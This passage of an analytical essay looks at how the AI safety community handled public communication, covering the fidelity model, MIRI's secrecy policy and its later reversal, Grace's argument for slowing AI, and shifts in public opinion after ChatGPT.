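Effective altruists had a more general theory for avoiding the mass media. Vaughan (2017), who worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism, set it out in *The fidelity model of spreading ideas*. Fidelity is how much of an idea survives when one person passes it to another. In the children's game of telephone, players whisper a message down a line, and it usually comes out garbled. If they forwarded the original message by email instead, the last player would receive an exact copy.

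Vaughan judged a way of spreading ideas by how many ideas it can cover, how much detail it allows, whether listeners are open to changing their minds, and whether the speaker can adjust to their reactions. A long private conversation does well on all four criteria, while a political argument on Twitter fails on each.

His example came from the movement's own experience. Some effective altruists had argued that taking a well-paid job and giving away much of the salary might do more good than working for a charity. One of them set out the idea, with all its qualifications, in a 15-page philosophy paper, and newspapers turned it into headlines such as "Join Wall Street. Save the world." The Centre for Effective Altruism became sceptical of the mass media and put more effort into conferences and local groups.

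Vaughan also used a model by Cotton-Barratt that separates how much people know about an idea from how favourably they feel towards it. A crude message can win some supporters at once while putting off people a better explanation would have persuaded later.

Suppose 10,000 people might take an interest in AI risk (the numbers are invented). A newspaper article reaches all of them. It wins over 1% and convinces 30% that the subject is silly. Long conversations win over 20% of the people who have them, but the community has staff time for only 200 conversations a year:

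article: 1% × 10,000 = 100 supporters, and 3,000 people put off

conversations: 20% × 200 = 40 supporters a year

supporters lost among those put off: 20% × 3,000 = 600

The article wins 100 supporters and loses 600, but the full loss assumes that the community had time to talk to all 3,000 people. At 200 conversations a year, that would have taken 15 years. If AI becomes dangerous in five years, there is time for only 1,000 conversations, so the article loses at most 200 of the 600. Both a shortage of staff and a belief that time is short therefore weaken the argument for slow persuasion. Conversations were a suitable way for a small community to choose its next members, but they could never have reached a whole electorate.

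Vaughan was writing about effective altruism in general. *Why we're getting the Fidelity Model wrong*, by a campaigner who had trained more than 500 activists, describes Vaughan's model as widely referenced in the movement. Many people in AI safety would therefore have known it, but that doesn't show how many turned down interviews because of it.

### Why MIRI stopped publishing

In November 2018 MIRI went further and made its research private by default. It would usually release a result only if it expected the release to make AI safer. The policy covered only research, so staff could still warn people about the danger in general terms. But Soares, MIRI's director, wrote that explaining the institute's thinking was no longer a priority.

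Part of Soares's reason was that MIRI's ideas might help someone build more powerful AI. He could not tell in advance whether they would be more like interval arithmetic or probability theory, the two examples he gave. Interval arithmetic calculates upper and lower limits for an answer instead of a single number. This guards against rounding errors but does not make computers any faster, so publishing a similar idea about AI would be harmless. Probability theory, however, helped researchers invent modern machine learning.

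Soares also thought that working in public inhibited his researchers. They had noticed that they avoided lines of thought that might be dangerous to publish. At closed retreats, where everyone knew the discussions would stay private, they reported thinking more freely. He also believed that this kind of progress often comes from small communities, and that MIRI was better at research than at influencing the wider field.

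Soares expected secrecy to make recruiting harder, reduce useful criticism and leave donors with less to judge. Ajeya Cotra, one of the experts McLean interviewed in 2023 and 2024, thought some researchers, including MIRI's, had been too secretive. She saw hidden results as a sign of poor quality.

The same drawbacks had stopped MIRI from adopting the policy years earlier. At that time, a shortage of money pushed it towards openness, because it needed to explain itself to donors and possible recruits. By 2018, money was less scarce and outreach seemed less like MIRI's particular strength, so it could adopt the policy and become less open.

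### The case for speaking up

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) challenged the community's restraint. The essay appeared three weeks after ChatGPT's release but drew on many months of earlier conversations. Grace thought people applied a double standard. Some had spent 15 years trying to design a perfectly good superhuman AI, yet dismissed slowing AI down because it would require too many people to cooperate.

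Grace quoted the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who feared that a push for regulation would fail and make AI researchers see the safety community as "enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites". She answered that many of those researchers were worried about AI too. The median respondent in a survey of machine learning researchers had put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 5% to 10%. She added that if the safety community could not risk offending AI companies, someone outside it could campaign instead.

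She also doubted that the public was hard to convince. She had discussed AI risk with Uber drivers, her therapist and a make-up artist, and couldn't remember ever having trouble with strangers. Such conversations are weak evidence, since people tend to humour a passenger or a customer, but there was little more evidence for the opposing view.

Another common objection was that if careful countries slowed down, reckless ones would win the race. Grace examined this with a simple game. Two players decide whether to build advanced AI, which costs one unit. If either builds, there is a 50% chance of a disaster in which both lose ten units. If there is no disaster, a player who built alone takes ten units from the other. When the rival does not build, the expected results are:

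build: −1 + 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 10 = −1

don't build: 0

When the rival does build, they are:

build: −1 + 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 0 = −6

don't build: 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × (−10) = −10

Each player should therefore copy the other, and both do best if neither builds. Without the risk of disaster, each player would always do better by building. So whether they race depends on how dangerous they believe AI is, and a public argument can change that belief.

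The conclusion depends on the numbers chosen. With these payoffs, building alone is worthwhile whenever the chance of disaster is below 45%, far above the 5% to 10% that the median researcher gave. But Grace made up the payoffs, and human extinction is much worse than losing ten times the cost of building. If the loss in a disaster were more than 170 times the cost of building, a player whose rival was not building should hold back even at a 5% risk.

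By 2024 MIRI had reversed its position on outreach and set out to convince the major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI systems worldwide (MIRI, 2024). It rejected advice to be more diplomatic because, it said, many other organisations were already taking a pragmatic approach, and many of their employees agreed with MIRI in private but softened the message in public. MIRI also thought that only a blunt message could motivate the drastic laws it wanted. It asked people who had known about the danger for years, but had discussed it only with other insiders, to reconsider their silence.

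The standards that had kept MIRI quiet also slowed its work once it wanted a large audience. It named staffing as its main constraint. It needed writers who were excellent communicators, used only valid arguments and shared its outlook. To illustrate with invented numbers, if one candidate in ten had each quality, and the qualities were unrelated, only one in a thousand would have all three. MIRI was also short of Yudkowsky's time and wanted another spokesperson. In *Communications in Hard Mode (My new job at MIRI)*, a member of the team attributed six months of disappointing output mainly to care for the institute's credibility.

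Soares (2025), in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, argued for candour by describing a dinner he had attended with an elected official. He had urged the other guests to say what they really believed, and the boldest of them suggested that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that a superintelligence wiping out humanity was a bigger worry, and that the process could start within three years.

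Soares's other evidence was the response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he was about to publish with Yudkowsky. They asked about seven national security professionals for an endorsement. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. But few of the famous strangers they emailed replied, and most of the elected officials and people working in AI they approached declined to comment. Soares was promoting the book, so he had an incentive to see these results as encouraging.

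### Would it have worked earlier?

A friend of Soares who helped draft SB 1047, the California AI bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, had rejected his advice to say plainly that AI threatened human extinction. The friend thought the bill had failed because it was slightly too controversial, while Soares thought politicians had seen it as a burden on an ordinary industry. Both could interpret the veto in line with what they already believed. When the endorsements arrived, the friend was surprised by how many people were willing to discuss the danger, but pointed out that the success of candour in 2025 does not show that it would have worked in 2023.

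The point applies even more to 2016, when a campaigner could show the public a program that played Go but had to ask people to imagine the rest. MIRI changed its strategy partly because the public and policymakers were more receptive in 2023 than it had expected, and it did not claim that they would have listened earlier. An early campaign might also have tied the subject to one political party. Ben Cottier, another of McLean's interviewees, warned that polarised issues make no progress, and a party that had opposed the idea for years might have found it hard to change its position once the evidence improved.

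This is a good reason for not having campaigned, but a weaker one for not having prepared to. Cottier thought the community should have had clearer arguments and better answers to objections ready when AI risk became mainstream. A few writers could have done much of that work before 2022 without giving interviews. The earlier restraint probably contributed to the shortage of communicators that MIRI described in 2024, because hardly anyone had trained for the job.

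### Did ChatGPT or the community bring about the public turn?

Many people were already uneasy about AI before ChatGPT. In a 2015 Monmouth University poll, 44% of Americans were at least somewhat worried that AI could one day threaten the human race's existence. In January 2023 the figure was 55%. FLI's open letter calling for a pause came two months later, so it can't explain the rise. Hollywood films or earlier warnings might explain some of it.

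The Pew Research Center asked Americans a broader question, about the growing use of AI in daily life. The share who were more concerned than excited was 37% in 2021 and 38% in December 2022, about two weeks after ChatGPT's release. By August 2023 it had reached 52%. The timing suggests that years of quiet work had little effect on public opinion and that something in 2023 had a large effect. But ChatGPT spread during the same eight months in which FLI, the Center for AI Safety and Geoffrey Hinton issued their warnings, so the polls can't separate the effects of the two. The question also covers worries about jobs and privacy, so the increase does not measure fear of extinction.

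FLI warned about advanced AI in open letters in January 2015 and March 2023, both with famous signatories, including Musk. The first letter led to a research programme. The second drew more than 30,000 signatures and helped start an international argument. Timing was not the only difference, because the second letter demanded a halt to some AI work, which is bigger news than the first letter's request for research. Even so, the second letter reached people who could test a powerful AI for themselves, and ChatGPT is the most obvious reason they could.

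People in the community also gave ChatGPT much of the credit. MIRI wrote that the chatbot's release seemed to have changed what many groups were willing to discuss, and Jamie Bernardi told McLean that it had set off the rush of interest among policymakers. MIRI considered the statements by Hinton and Yoshua Bengio pivotal too. Yudkowsky's *TIME* article calling for an end to large training runs was the magazine's most visited page for a week.

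ChatGPT therefore probably explains when the public turn came, while the community had more influence on what people talked about. Without the community's letters and spokespeople, the debate might have concentrated on jobs, cheating in schools and discrimination. But the community also contributed somewhat to the timing, since safety researchers had helped develop the method that made ChatGPT so easy to use.

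### Did the backlash come?

The first of Karnofsky's fears came partly true. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei complains that some of the least sensible voices became the most prominent in 2023 and 2024, often through sensational social media accounts. He says they used quasi-religious language and demanded extreme action without the evidence to justify it. Six of McLean's 17 interviewees also criticised the community's messages, and four of them thought some of its voices were too extreme or weird. David Krueger, however, thought people had been too timid. MIRI had expected worse but found that the quality of discussion had greatly improved.

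Premature regulation mostly did not happen. The largest exception is the European Union's AI Act, but the European Commission had proposed it in 2021, before the public turn. In California, legislators weakened SB 1047 before the governor vetoed it. Karnofsky had feared that alarm would push governments into hasty action, but in America the opponents of regulation were stronger. Anyone who thinks that even the AI Act and SB 1047 were too strict can still say that he was right.

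His fear about researchers came true for some of them. From 2023 on, Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, publicly attacked the warnings of extinction. They did so largely because they feared the warnings would lead to harmful regulation, especially of open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify. But the field as a whole did not turn against the subject. Hundreds of AI scientists signed the statement on extinction risk, and two of the field's most honoured figures became the best-known campaigners on the issue.

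There was also a political backlash, which Amodei argues was inevitable once extreme voices dominated. He says the issue became polarised and gridlocked, and that by 2025 and 2026 AI's opportunities, rather than its risks, were driving many political decisions. He runs a company that strict rules would constrain, although he also says some government action will be necessary. He does not measure how much the campaigners were to blame.

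Some of the resistance has a simpler explanation. Soares quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who objected that regulation would put America behind China, and J.D. Vance, who said it would protect established technology companies from new competitors. Politicians could have made both arguments against a bill that nobody had connected with human extinction.

Public opinion did not swing back the way politicians' priorities did. In 2025 Pew found that 50% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, almost the same share as in 2023. Interest in extinction was less steady. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) describes a public that had moved on to using AI for work, school and children's birthday parties. Yet Soares and Yudkowsky's book had become a *New York Times* bestseller by September 2025, when Soares discussed it with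 the Carnegie Endowment's Jon Bateman in *Will AI Kill Us All?*. Three months earlier, Soares had written that several members of Congress praised the book in private but none would yet endorse it in public.
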